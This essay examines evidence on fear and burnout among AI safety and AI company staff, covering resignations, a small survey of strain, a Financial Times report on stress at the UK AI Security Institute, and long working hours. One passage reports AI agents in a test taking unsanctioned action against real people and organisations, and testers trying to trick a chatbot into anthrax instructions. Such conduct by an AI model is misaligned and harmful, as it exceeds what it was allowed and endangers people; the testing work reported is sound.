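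In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the writer Nathan Hamiel (2026) makes a more detailed case for a similar conclusion. He points out that Coxon's prediction relies on AI systems rapidly improving themselves until they become superintelligent. Hamiel says there is no evidence yet of such rapid improvement, and that superintelligence remains speculative. He wants people who predict extinction to explain how it would happen, but finds that they usually reply that a sufficiently powerful AI would "figure it out", which he calls "magic, not technology".

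Hamiel is right that nobody has built a superintelligence, but he overstates the lack of evidence about self-improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models were already writing most of the new code in the company's codebase. Writing code is only one part of AI research, so this doesn't show that runaway self-improvement is coming. It does mean that staff who expect AI research to speed up are drawing on what they have seen at work, not just on films.

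Hamiel's demand for details is harder to answer. Michael Tontchev, a safety engineer at Meta, gave the usual reply in his comment on the pacing letter, where he compared the situation to playing chess against a superintelligence. We can be confident of losing to a much stronger player without knowing which moves will beat us. The reply works if AI becomes that much stronger than us and if the real world is enough like chess for the more intelligent side to win. Hamiel rejects both assumptions, and the number of frightened employees can't show whether he is right.

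Hamiel also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which could not show in any of its scenarios that AI would definitely create an extinction threat, but could not rule it out. He thinks people like Coxon exaggerate tiny probabilities of this sort. But failing to show that a threat is definite doesn't show that its probability is tiny.

Hamiel recommends Gary Marcus's reply to the extinction warnings. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies' claims, has argued for years that AI could do terrible harm but is very unlikely to cause extinction, because people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. This is a strong objection to the words "kill us all", and many expert forecasters partly agree with it. The AI experts in Karger and colleagues' study, for example, thought a catastrophe about four times as likely as extinction.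 The objection is weaker against permanent disempowerment, which wouldn't require killing everyone. Hamiel concedes that his own estimate for disempowerment is "certainly higher than 0".

The most useful criticism for understanding staff is Hamiel's argument that people who predict doom live in bubbles, where they keep meeting others who do the same. Sympathetic accounts describe something similar. CNN's former AI company researcher said that extinction was a common subject at parties in Silicon Valley, and VandeHei and Allen portray a typical Anthropic employee as spending nights and weekends discussing it with "similar AI obsessives". If these accounts are accurate, frightened employees may have formed their opinions partly by listening to one another. Their fear would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence of danger than if each of them had become frightened independently.

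Only the accusation of marketing casts doubt on whether the fear is sincere. Hamiel argues that AI companies welcome talk of doom because a technology powerful enough to wipe out humanity sounds like a good investment. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Attracting investors may explain why the companies tolerate such warnings from their staff, but not why Coxon would give up his Anthropic shares to deliver one, or call for a slowdown that could hurt both companies.

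Some journalists objected more to the warning's effect than to its truth. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon left the public anxious without explaining what anyone should do. Coxon later suggested pressing AI companies for more transparency and said that any slowdown would have to include China, though a worried reader can do little about either. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) argues that people who blindly believe such claims will miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval. Coxon answered that superintelligence would arrive so soon after mass unemployment that the unemployment would be "a brief preliminary". Anyone who doubts his timeline has good reason to side with Albergotti.

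### Earlier resignations

Several researchers had left AI companies with public warnings before Coxon did, but they were not all worried about extinction. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had lost out to "shiny products". He moved to Anthropic, and in 2026 he signed the pacing letter. In January 2025, Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI and called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he did not specify why he was leaving, so his departure is uncertain evidence of existential worry. Zoë Hitzig's departure from OpenAI that same week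 is not evidence of it, because she warned about AI's potential for "manipulating users" (CNN, 2026). Unlike Leike, Adler and Sharma, who had all worked on safety, Coxon had helped to train the models.

### Those who leave and those who stay

A resignation is good evidence that someone is unhappy with their job or its consequences, but it doesn't show how large they think the risk from AI is. Coxon and Hubinger both think there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone, yet Coxon left the industry and Hubinger still works at Anthropic. They may disagree about whether staying helps, or they may differ in their savings, families and other job prospects.

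Coxon's explanation for resigning includes more than his view of the risk. He wrote that "part of resigning was a feeling of hopelessness about the future". Slashdot also reports that he disagreed with Anthropic's leaders about whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to their race. A colleague with the same risk estimate might have stayed if they had more faith in diplomacy, or less faith that leaving would change anything.

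One departure from a company of more than 5,000 people is almost no evidence of how many of the others are worried. A resignation like Coxon's could easily have happened whether 1% or 60% of them gave extinction a high probability. Few resignations wouldn't show that staff are calm either, since leaving is expensive and some people who fear AI believe they can do more about it from inside. If the most worried tend to leave, the remaining staff will be slightly calmer on average.

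The replies to Coxon are better evidence about the staff who stayed than his resignation is. Hubinger and Thomas agreed with him publicly while they still had jobs and shares to protect, and their posts show that at least some current staff hold high risk estimates or feel afraid. But they took only a modest risk, because Amodei published his own call for the industry to slow down within days of the resignation. An Anthropic employee who said that AI might kill everyone was therefore not defying him, and the post was less surprising than a similar one from an Nvidia employee would have been.

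Staff may also be issuing more warnings now because they think they are running out of time to be heard. Employees told CNN that as AI gets better at doing their jobs, companies will need them less and they will lose their bargaining power. Someone whose level of worry hasn't changed since 2023 would therefore have a new reason to speak up in 2026. The letters and resignations have become more prominent, but without repeated anonymous polls we can't tell how much of that comes from growing fear and how much from staff expecting to lose their influence.

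## A 2026 survey of strain among people working on existential risk

The most direct evidence on strain comes from a 2026 survey of people who work on existential risk and other large problems. Signing a letter or resigning can show that someone is worried, but not whether the worry stops them from resting or doing their job. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website Clearer Thinking, ran the survey with his team and presented the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to choose careers in which they can do a lot of good.

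Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, according to the transcript on the 80,000 Hours website, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. The podcast's host, Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, puts the total at about 80. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. They ticked the problems they faced on a list:

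| Problem | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing you aren't good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent ticked six problems. The nine shares in the table add up to 408%, or about four problems per person, so the list probably included other problems whose figures Greenberg's team has not published.

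Fifty-two percent of respondents said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. These answers are self-reported and don't show whether anyone missed a deadline or took sick leave.

Greenberg nevertheless said that very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder. Successful treatment may be one reason, since some respondents had tried therapy or medication and found it especially helpful. Rodriguez describes the usual pattern as "chronic strain", in which people could still function but struggled to rest, stay motivated and set limits on their work.

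### What people ticked, and what they wrote

Fear of death was the closest of the nine problems to a fear of extinction, and it was the least common. The 22% who ticked it could mean their own death, their loved ones' or other people's. About 9% mentioned it when describing their difficulties in their own words. The 54% who ticked anxiety or worry may include people who dread a catastrophe, but also people who are nervous about something unrelated, such as a grant application.

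Loneliness shows a similar gap. On the list, 32% ticked loneliness and 28% ticked relationship difficulties, but only about 13% mentioned either when writing freely. People in the University College London survey also ticked far more on a list than they raised unprompted.

The 59% figure for burnout is also hard to interpret. Greenberg said it covers anyone with some experience of burnout, and that the word can mean anything from losing motivation to feeling too stressed to function. Someone who ticked the box after a bad month might have scored low on every part of a standard burnout questionnaire.

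Another question was how difficult the work had been for people's mental health. A couple of respondents complained that they couldn't answer that it had helped. Hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems, and working on the risk had largely resolved it. Others wrote that their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the danger. Because respondents could report harm but not improvement, the results would make the work look worse for mental health than it is, at least on average.

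### The "low-grade emergency state"

Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They described patients in a "chronic, low-grade emergency state". Fear normally prepares the body for a short burst of action and fades when the danger passes. But if someone believes that humanity is in danger, and their job reminds them of it every day, the fear doesn't fade. They become hypervigilant, compulsively check the news and social media, and feel that they mustn't slow down.

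Greenberg thinks checking the news can keep the fear going. He has a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. Facing a fear usually weakens it, but this friend constantly checks the weather forecast and cancels unless conditions are perfect. Each time he lands safely, he learns only that flying is safe if you watch the weather closely enough, so he stays just as afraid. Someone who reads every announcement about AI may be learning a similar lesson.

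Rodriguez herself raised the objection that flying is safe and existential risks are not, and answered that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg added that the news rarely reveals a new danger and mostly reminds people of one they already knew about. He suggested choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest.

According to the therapists, the stress can turn into burnout as people spend longer working on these problems. Some patients repeatedly work as hard as they can, neglect their own needs and then crash. One survey respondent described swinging between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". Another wrote that because the world's needs are effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". In the job demands-resources model, this lack of a stopping point makes existential stakes a demand.

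Therapists can describe this pattern but not how common it is, because they mostly meet people who have sought help. The survey doesn't show how common it is either. The 68% who had trouble switching off may include many people in a permanent state of emergency, but ordinary overwork also makes it hard to switch off.

### Who answered

With so few respondents, chance alone could have changed the results considerably. The standard error of a percentage, which measures how much it typically varies from one random sample to another, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. For 45% of 80 people, that is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 80), or about 5.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 11 points, so the true share of people who had considered cutting back or leaving could plausibly be from 34% to 56%. If only 60 people answered that question,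 the range would be 32% to 58%.

The ranking of the problems is also uncertain. Imposter syndrome came second and anxiety fifth, but the gap between them was only about five people out of 80.

These margins assume that the 80 people were a random sample of the field, but they were volunteers. Clearer Thinking's invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum described a survey about "the psychological challenges of various kinds" that come with working on high-impact problems. People who had struggled with such challenges had an obvious reason to take part, while people who felt fine might have assumed the survey was not for them. AI Impacts avoided this problem by keeping its invitation neutral. Clearer Thinking's survey also has no response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation.

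If people who had considered cutting back or leaving were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, a true share of 21% would produce the survey's 45%. If they were twice as likely, the true share would be 29%. Both figures are below the range given by sampling error alone. A larger survey with the same invitation would have the same bias.

Research on universities suggests that self-selection bias can be large. Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers*, combined studies covering 138,446 doctoral students and postdocs. On a scale of symptom severity from 0 to 100, studies of whoever was easy to recruit averaged about 36, while those that used random samples or surveyed everyone averaged about 19. The two kinds of study may differ in other ways, but self-selection is a likely reason for much of the gap.

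The bias could also run in the other direction, since exhausted people may not feel like filling in a questionnaire. People who have left the field may no longer read the forum, although Clearer Thinking invited them too. If some of them answered, the 45% may include people who had already left.

Another problem is that the published results combine all the groups Clearer Thinking invited, including people working on climate change, animal welfare and global health. Someone who works on factory farming may be upset by images of suffering that is happening now, while an AI safety researcher may be upset by something that might never happen, so one person's answers may not show how the other feels. People working on animal welfare also have less reason to fear death because of their work, so the 22% may understate how common that fear is in AI safety.

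Even separate figures for people working in AI safety would be imprecise. If they made up half of the 80 respondents, the margin of error on a figure of 45% would grow from 11 to 15 percentage points. The results are also weak evidence about engineers at AI companies, most of whom do a different job and did not choose it to prevent a catastrophe.

### The dispute over causes

In the summer of 2026, Julian Hazell, who works on AI safety and has felt anxious about AI, argued in an Effective Altruism Forum post that the survey was evidence of a big problem for the field. Hazell acknowledged that the respondents were self-selected but still thought the rates were high, and assumed without checking that AI safety workers were doing about as badly as the other respondents, or worse.

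Hazell also used an AI model, Claude Fable 5, to estimate how much work the AI safety field was losing to poor mental health. The result was 6–7% of total output, with an 80% range of roughly 3% to 13%. Hazell had only skimmed the calculation but suspected that the true loss was larger. The estimate is not much better than a guess, because nobody has measured how much less people in the field get done under strain.

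People replying to the survey disagreed about whether the stakes of the work cause the strain or whether the jobs would be stressful anyway. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a 2023 post by a psychotherapist, had already argued for the first explanation. It describes patterns among AI safety clients that seemed highly specific to the field, and says they arise because AI safety "is not an ordinary field to work in".

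*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* makes a narrower version of this argument, that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope, not overwork, because people are working on something they expect to fail and think failure will kill them. This must be true of some people, but it doesn't fit the survey very well. About 59% of respondents ticked burnout and only 29% ticked hopelessness or depression, so at least half of those with burnout did not tick hopelessness or depression.

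The forum user zsolt kelly bene made the main case for the second explanation, arguing that young academics have similar problems without believing that the world may end. They too work long hours, compete for status, have weak boundaries between work and home, and don't know where their careers are going. The commenter accepted that the stakes probably add to the strain, but warned that people in AI safety have a reason to exaggerate how much, because it is more flattering to blame the importance of their work than a badly organised job.

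Some of what Rodriguez said about herself supports this. She had believed she found it hard to rest because her work mattered so much. On reflection, she realised that she also wanted people to admire her for working hard and her manager to think well of her, as many people in ordinary offices do.

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with universities. Academia is notorious for bad pay, too many qualified candidates and little job security, while AI safety is relatively well funded. The commenter argued that if people in both fields are under the same strain even though academics have worse jobs, something else must be hurting people in AI safety, most likely the stakes of their work.

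Both arguments rely on two assumptions, that the rates really are similar and that we know which field has the worse jobs.

### Are the rates really similar?

The academic figures in the discussion came from a chatbot, as zsolt kelly bene said openly:

| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Figure quoted for academia |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble switching off | 68% | 78% named work–life balance as a top-five concern |
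| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% in one study, 17% in another |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 26.5% in one study, 24% in another |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely lonely |
| Considered leaving | 45%, including cutting back | 51%, because of mental health concerns related to work |

The lower figures for anxiety and depression match their original source, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021). It estimated that 24% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety. A small mistake in the comment is that both figures are attributed to nine studies of 15,626 students, which is correct only for anxiety. The depression figure comes from 16 studies of 23,469 students.

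The loneliness figure also holds up. Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues (2022), in *Doctoral researchers’ mental health and PhD training satisfaction*, found severe loneliness in almost a quarter of 222 doctoral researchers. The study took place during a COVID-19 lockdown in Germany, when many other people were lonely too.

More recent estimates are higher. Dreisoerner and colleagues estimate that about 30% of young researchers have elevated symptoms of depression, and about 30% have elevated symptoms of anxiety. They estimate that depressive symptoms are two to three times as common in this group as among people of the same age in the general population, and that anxiety symptoms are three to five times as common.

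Strain in AI safety can look unusually high or unusually low depending on which academic study it is compared with, because results vary widely between studies. In those that Satinsky and colleagues combined, the share of students with depression ranged from 10% to 47%. *Mental Health Among Spanish Doctoral Students* (2025) reports that, of 1,265 students at a university in Barcelona, 46.5% passed the cut-off for depression and 40.6% the cut-off for anxiety.

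The bigger problem is that the two columns of the table measure different things. In most of the academic studies, students counted as anxious or depressed only if they scored above a set threshold on a questionnaire about their recent symptoms. Greenberg's respondents only had to tick "anxiety or worry" on a list. Many people who worry about their work would tick that box without coming near the threshold, so we can't tell from the 54% whether Greenberg's respondents are more anxious than doctoral students.

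Greenberg's statement about clinical disorders is closer to what the academic studies measured, and it suggests the opposite. If very few of his respondents had anxiety or depressive disorders, while about three in ten young academics reach the screening thresholds, people working on existential risk may be in better mental health than doctoral students. That would be evidence against the view that the stakes make the work exceptionally harmful.

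We can't be confident in this without knowing how many people "very few" means or what threshold the team used. Satinsky and colleagues note that screening questionnaires identify about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do. Halving the academic rate to adjust for this would still leave about 15%, which is probably more than most people would call very few. Greenberg's team could largely resolve the question by publishing the scores.

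### Short fellowships and scarce jobs

The second assumption was that jobs in AI safety are more secure than those in universities. zsolt kelly bene disputed this, pointing out that many people enter the field through temporary fellowships. A 2026 projection put research fellowship places that year at 2,000 to 2,500. A 2025 estimate counted only about 1,100 full-time staff at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, although it probably missed many people elsewhere.

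The commenter noted that these numbers aren't directly comparable, because several fellows can use the same desk in a year. If the average fellowship is full-time and lasts three months, 2,000 to 2,500 places a year means about 500 to 625 fellows at any one time. That is still a large group for such a small field, and most of them will soon need to apply for something else.

The best data on what happens to fellows come from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. After finishing, 63% of past participants applied for funding to continue as independent researchers. MATS also followed up with one group of 18 people five months after an extension of the programme. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for doctorates, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. MATS partly blamed a shortage of safety jobs, but the group was so small that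 one more person finding work would have cut the unemployment rate from 17% to 11%.

Other evidence of constant churn is mixed. Among 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships in AI safety or governance, 11.1% went on to do another, though some of the others may have relied on short grants instead. About 80% of MATS participants stay in AI safety, but they could be moving between temporary posts. Nobody has published a census showing how many people in the field have permanent jobs.

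So AI safety workers don't generally have secure jobs. Postdocs also work on temporary contracts, but theirs usually last years rather than months. The commenter concedes, though, that some fellowships pay well, and a researcher with savings may worry less about a gap between jobs. Greenberg's published results don't show how many respondents had permanent posts, so we can't tell whether people on short contracts reported more problems.

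Job insecurity is also a less certain explanation for poor mental health in universities than participants in the dispute assumed. Dreisoerner and colleagues blame structural problems, such as short contracts and a shortage of permanent positions, but largely by elimination, because traits such as gender, age and academic discipline explained little of the variation between studies. They also compared countries that offer structured contracts and secure careers with countries where researchers depend on grants, and found no significant difference in how much distress researchers reported. The grouping was crude, and the team used AI language models to help create it, so the result doesn't rule out job insecurity as a cause. But if insecurity were the main cause, we might have expected some difference between the groups.

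Surveys that compare individuals can examine more causes at once. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* (Berry, Niven and C. Hazell, 2021) found that occupational, demographic, psychological and social factors all helped to predict which students had symptoms. The same is probably true of AI safety, where a researcher might be anxious by temperament, afraid of extinction and about to run out of funding.

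Academics also report problems that might seem peculiar to people working on existential risk. The 56% of Greenberg's respondents who selected guilt may feel that resting is a betrayal of humanity, but Dreisoerner and colleagues describe a culture of overwork in universities in which people also feel guilty about taking breaks.

### Loneliness in Australia and New Zealand

Loneliness could support either explanation. The therapists told Rodriguez that their patients often feel isolated because friends and relatives think they are alarmist, weird or in a cult. But someone who works alone on a six-month grant might be lonely because they have no colleagues, whatever they believe about AI.

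*2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel* reports a survey of current and aspiring AI safety workers in Australia and New Zealand. About two-thirds often or sometimes felt lonely or disconnected, twice the share of Greenberg's respondents who ticked loneliness or isolation. The organiser wanted to find career barriers that a local AI safety group could remove, and warned that the results would contain errors because the organiser was not a social scientist or statistician.

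The gap between the two surveys doesn't show that people in Australia and New Zealand are twice as lonely, because many people feel lonely sometimes without considering it one of the psychological challenges of their work. The Australian and New Zealand survey also included people who were still trying to get into the field and may have had few or no colleagues in it. Most AI safety organisations are far from both countries. Distance and lack of work are therefore plausible causes of loneliness there, along with holding a frightening belief that few people nearby share.

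### A comparison that could separate the explanations

Doctoral students in general are a poor comparison group, because they differ from AI safety workers in their pay, subjects, supervisors and career prospects as well as in the stakes of their work. A better one would be people who do technical work on AI but not on safety. They have similar skills, and many live in the same cities and could apply for the same jobs. Researchers would need to give both groups the same questionnaire, with an invitation that didn't mention mental health, and to separate people with permanent jobs from those on short contracts. The two explanations predict different results:

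| Group | If the stakes cause the strain | If insecure jobs cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers with permanent jobs | High strain | Low strain |
| Safety researchers on short contracts | High strain | High strain |
| Other AI researchers with permanent jobs | Low strain | Low strain |
| Other AI researchers on short contracts | Low strain | High strain |

Safety researchers with permanent jobs and other AI researchers on short contracts are the most informative groups to survey, because the two explanations predict opposite results for them. Safety fellows are the easiest to find, through training programmes, but surveying only them would not show which explanation is right, since both predict that fellows will be under strain.

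The results might not fit either column neatly. The two causes seem quite likely to make each other worse, in which case safety researchers on short contracts would be under more strain than the two effects added together would predict. Someone who thinks that AI could kill everyone within a few years, and who has three months of funding left, may feel that they are failing humanity as well as struggling to pay the rent. The stakes may also cause strain indirectly, by leading people to accept insecure jobs that they would otherwise turn down.

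Even this comparison couldn't rule out that anxious people are more likely to choose safety work. Greenberg says he has had a worrier's personality all his life, and someone like him might have been just as tense in another profession. To check, researchers would have to question people before they enter the field and again afterwards. MATS could do this fairly easily by giving its applicants a short questionnaire and repeating it a year later with both those it accepted and those it turned down. If strain fell when people found permanent jobs and their risk estimates stayed the same, that would be good evidence that job insecurity had caused much of the strain.

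The main cause of the strain would affect what kind of help is worth paying for. Hazell suggested a network of therapists who understand AI safety, peer support groups, and less admiration for people who overwork. If the stakes are the main cause, specialised therapists could be particularly valuable, because an ordinary therapist may ask a client to reconsider the evidence for their fear. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for people who have spent years examining it. If insecurity is the main cause, funders might do more good by offering two-year grants instead of three-month ones.

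## Reports of burnout at the UK AI Security Institute and AI companies

On 22 September 2026, the Financial Times published "AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society". Four people with knowledge of the matter told the newspaper that several staff at Britain's AI Security Institute were off work with stress and having counselling. The article also described burnout and departures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Greenberg's respondents, by contrast, reported strain by ticking boxes, and the published results don't show whether any of them missed work because of it.

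The institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models, often before companies release them. In Britain, employees who are ill for more than a week normally need a note from a doctor or another health professional. If the absences lasted that long, a clinician had judged these people unfit to work, which is better evidence of harm than reporting burnout in a survey.

The number of people on leave is less clear. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (이, 2026), a South Korean newspaper's account of the investigation, describes staff taking leave or getting counselling, so some may have had counselling while still at work. Its headline also describes AI developers taking sick leave and resigning one after another, but the sick leave was at an institute that tests models and doesn't develop them.

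### Deadlines and alarm

The four sources attributed the stress to intense testing before the release of new models and to alarm that the technology was spreading faster than expected and improving rapidly. The Financial Times headline mentions the fear but not the testing.

AI companies choose their own release dates, and the institute has to fit its testing around them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to News Times (2026). Staff may have had more than six days, since testing may have begun earlier, but they evidently had to produce findings quickly.

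The work itself can also be alarming. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes four experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they tried again with an algorithm they had built for the purpose. The AI Security Institute also disclosed that AI agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

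Someone who sees such results at work may well find them frightening. But "threat to society" covers both human extinction and disasters that humanity could survive, such as an anthrax attack or a serious hack. The staff on leave may have feared extinction, something less severe or nothing in particular.

Working for the government also brings frustrations unrelated to the dangers of AI. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* mentions rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance, which can prevent experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings.

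The job also has attractions, or "resources" in the job demands-resources model. On its recruitment page, which is not neutral evidence, the institute promises supportive colleagues, help with operations and early responsibility for important problems. But a researcher at the institute also calls the variety of the work "tremendous fun" in *Reflections on AISI*. The same researcher doubts that any single approach to alignment is very likely to succeed, so it is evidently possible to enjoy the work without being optimistic about the problem.

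### How the two causes could reinforce each other

Suppose Marta, the researcher who left medical imaging for a safety team, has ten days to test a new model and needs fifteen. She thinks the model might help somebody make a biological weapon, and a later fix would come too late for the victims, so she works through both weekends. If it were a photo-editing app, she would check the main features, list what she had not tested and go home, because the company could fix any remaining bugs later.

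Her fear has made it harder for her to miss the deadline and to justify resting afterwards, so she spends her first free evening reading about the next model. She starts the next test tired and has to work longer to do it properly.

The deadline can also increase the fear. Because Marta had to rush, she doesn't know what she missed, and the company has now released the model to millions of people. With another five days, she might have found a serious problem or satisfied herself that there wasn't one, and either result would have left her with less to wonder about at night.

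The power to delay a release would give Marta more time to test and less to worry about afterwards. Some former AI company staff say they had little influence of this kind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese article on New York Magazine's interviews with eight of them, reports complaints that leaders listened carefully and promised change, then did nothing.

If several people went on leave after a major release, it would be difficult to tell whether deadlines or alarm was the cause, because a much more capable model brings both. A better test would compare the institute's testers with colleagues who see the same alarming results but work on longer research projects. If only the testers were under unusual strain, deadlines would be the more likely cause. Similar strain in both groups would suggest that alarm mattered more.

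### Long hours at AI companies

Working hours at some AI companies are long enough to exhaust people who have no fear of extinction. In October 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest companies were regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has about three hours a day left for everything else if they work 90 hours a week, and less than two if they work 100.

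Most staff probably don't work this much. The long hours are concentrated among people who improve the core models or build new abilities into products, according to *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks* (Olsen and Bobrowsky, 2025), a repost of the Journal's report. PYMNTS's headline, *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, leaves out that qualification.

Start-ups can be more open about the hours they expect. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, wrote that weeks of more than 80 hours were becoming the norm at AI start-ups, and that some had put such hours in their employment contracts. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) describes a job advertisement from the start-up Sonatic that required on-site work seven days a week and offered free housing and a subscription to a dating service.

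The long hours continued into August 2026, when the BBC reported on staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. They described working 70 to 90 hours a week, working weekend shifts and being moved to AI projects they had not chosen, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks*. TechSpot adds that staff regularly had "crisis meetings" and could suddenly lose their jobs after "super cut-throat" performance reviews. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic replied to the BBC's request for comment.

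In the job demands-resources model, these conditions make burnout likely, whatever employees think AI will do to humanity. The hours and the reviews are heavy demands, and people who can't choose their projects lack control.

Candice Thompson, a therapist who treats founders, executives and employees in Silicon Valley, gives a similar account of other tech workers in *Psychotherapist Says Workers May Be Struggling With AI* (Mousicos, 2026). She says they are "at the whim of" companies rapidly turning themselves into AI businesses. They don't always like the new direction, and they worry about losing their jobs. Thompson thinks this is creating "quite an anxious space for tech workers".

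The figures for hours mostly come from what staff told journalists, and people who report very long weeks tend to overestimate them. Spending records avoid that problem. Axios cites data from the payments company Ramp, which found that more people in San Francisco were using company cards to order takeaways at weekends in 2025. This supports the claim that weekend work has increased, but it doesn't show how many hours people worked.

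Long hours are also partly connected to the stakes. Olsen and Bobrowsky report that the big companies see their work as critical to a turning point in history, and in Mint's reprint of the article, several top researchers compare their situation to war. People may work 90 hours a week to prevent a catastrophe, beat a rival or get rich, and they will be exhausted whatever the reason. Fear may therefore be one cause of the exhaustion, but the long hours can explain it without fear.

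### Burnout and departures are different things

In February 2026, Hieu Pham, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing" (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). Later that month he left the company, saying that he was burnt out and would seek treatment in Vietnam, his home country. He said the decline in mental health he "used to scoff at" was "real, miserable, scary, and dangerous" (Tuoi Tre News, *Vietnamese AI researcher Pham Hy Hieu leaves OpenAI citing burnout*).

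In the part of his post quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenAI engineer quits, citing burnout*, Pham attributed his burnout to his work, writing that "the intensive work came with a price". He was also proud of helping to create systems he thought would improve people's lives. Fear may still have contributed to the burnout, or exhaustion may have made the threat feel more real, and Pham himself might not know which.

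Other people left because of the risk but did not mention exhaustion. In September 2026, Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Engels has long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20% and believes "there are no adults in the room". Joe Benton, who had led an Anthropic team working on how to supervise AI systems smarter than people, moved to METR at about the same time. Benton thought that humanity might not survive the race to build such systems, and wanted to inform the public from outside the company. Both went straight to another job on the same problem, which we would not expect of people who could no longer cope with it.

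The eight people New York Magazine interviewed had left for different reasons. According to 不懂经, some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better outside the companies. Counting departures would therefore be a poor way to measure burnout.

### A comparison with climate scientists

Climate scientists also study a global threat, but without deadlines set by AI companies. In 2021, the journal Nature sent an anonymous survey to 233 scientists who helped write a major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Of the 92 who replied, more than 60% said they experienced anxiety, grief or other distress because of their concerns about climate change. Just under half said global warming had made them reconsider major decisions, such as where to live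 or whether to have children.

The response rate was about 40%, and distressed scientists may have been more likely to reply. But because Nature knew how many people it had invited, we can calculate a minimum. More than 60% of the 92 respondents is at least 56 people, so even if every author who didn't reply was untroubled, 24% of those invited were distressed. We can't do a similar calculation for people working on AI from either Greenberg's survey or the Financial Times investigation.

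Nature's question also specified the cause of the distress, unlike the "anxiety or worry" box on Greenberg's list. Many of these authors must have been busy, since they wrote the report unpaid on top of their usual jobs, but they were answering a question about climate change, not their workload. Their answers make it more plausible that alarm at what AI can do is distressing the institute's staff, whether or not deadlines are also distressing them.

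Nature's findings don't show that distress about climate change is making climate scientists ill. This distress is closer to fear than to strain, and a scientist can grieve over a dying coral reef and still sleep well. Nature also didn't ask scientists in other fields the same question. Many people who have never read a climate paper are anxious about the climate, so we can't tell how much of the climate scientists' distress came from studying it.

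An AI catastrophe is a prediction that many experts reject, whereas climate scientists can measure damage that has already happened. That might make the AI threat easier to stop thinking about. But climate change unfolds over decades, while a tester at the institute may have to revise their idea of what AI can do several times a year.

### What four anonymous sources can establish

If the Financial Times' four sources knew about the absences first-hand, we can be fairly confident that some staff were off work with stress. Journalists normally know who their anonymous sources are, and four people are less likely to be wrong than one. But they may all have been talking about the same two or three colleagues, or repeating what they had heard from each other.

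"Several" is also a small number for the institute, which says it has more than 100 technical staff as well as people working on policy and operations. Five people on leave would be less than 5% of all staff. A few absences for stress over a year would be unremarkable in many workplaces of that size, but five in the same week would be more worrying.

The sources are least reliable on the causes of burnout. A sick note may list "stress" without specifying whether it came from a deadline, a frightening test result or a divorce. Colleagues have to guess or rely on what the person told them, and someone might find it easier to say they were worried about humanity than to admit they couldn't keep up with their work.

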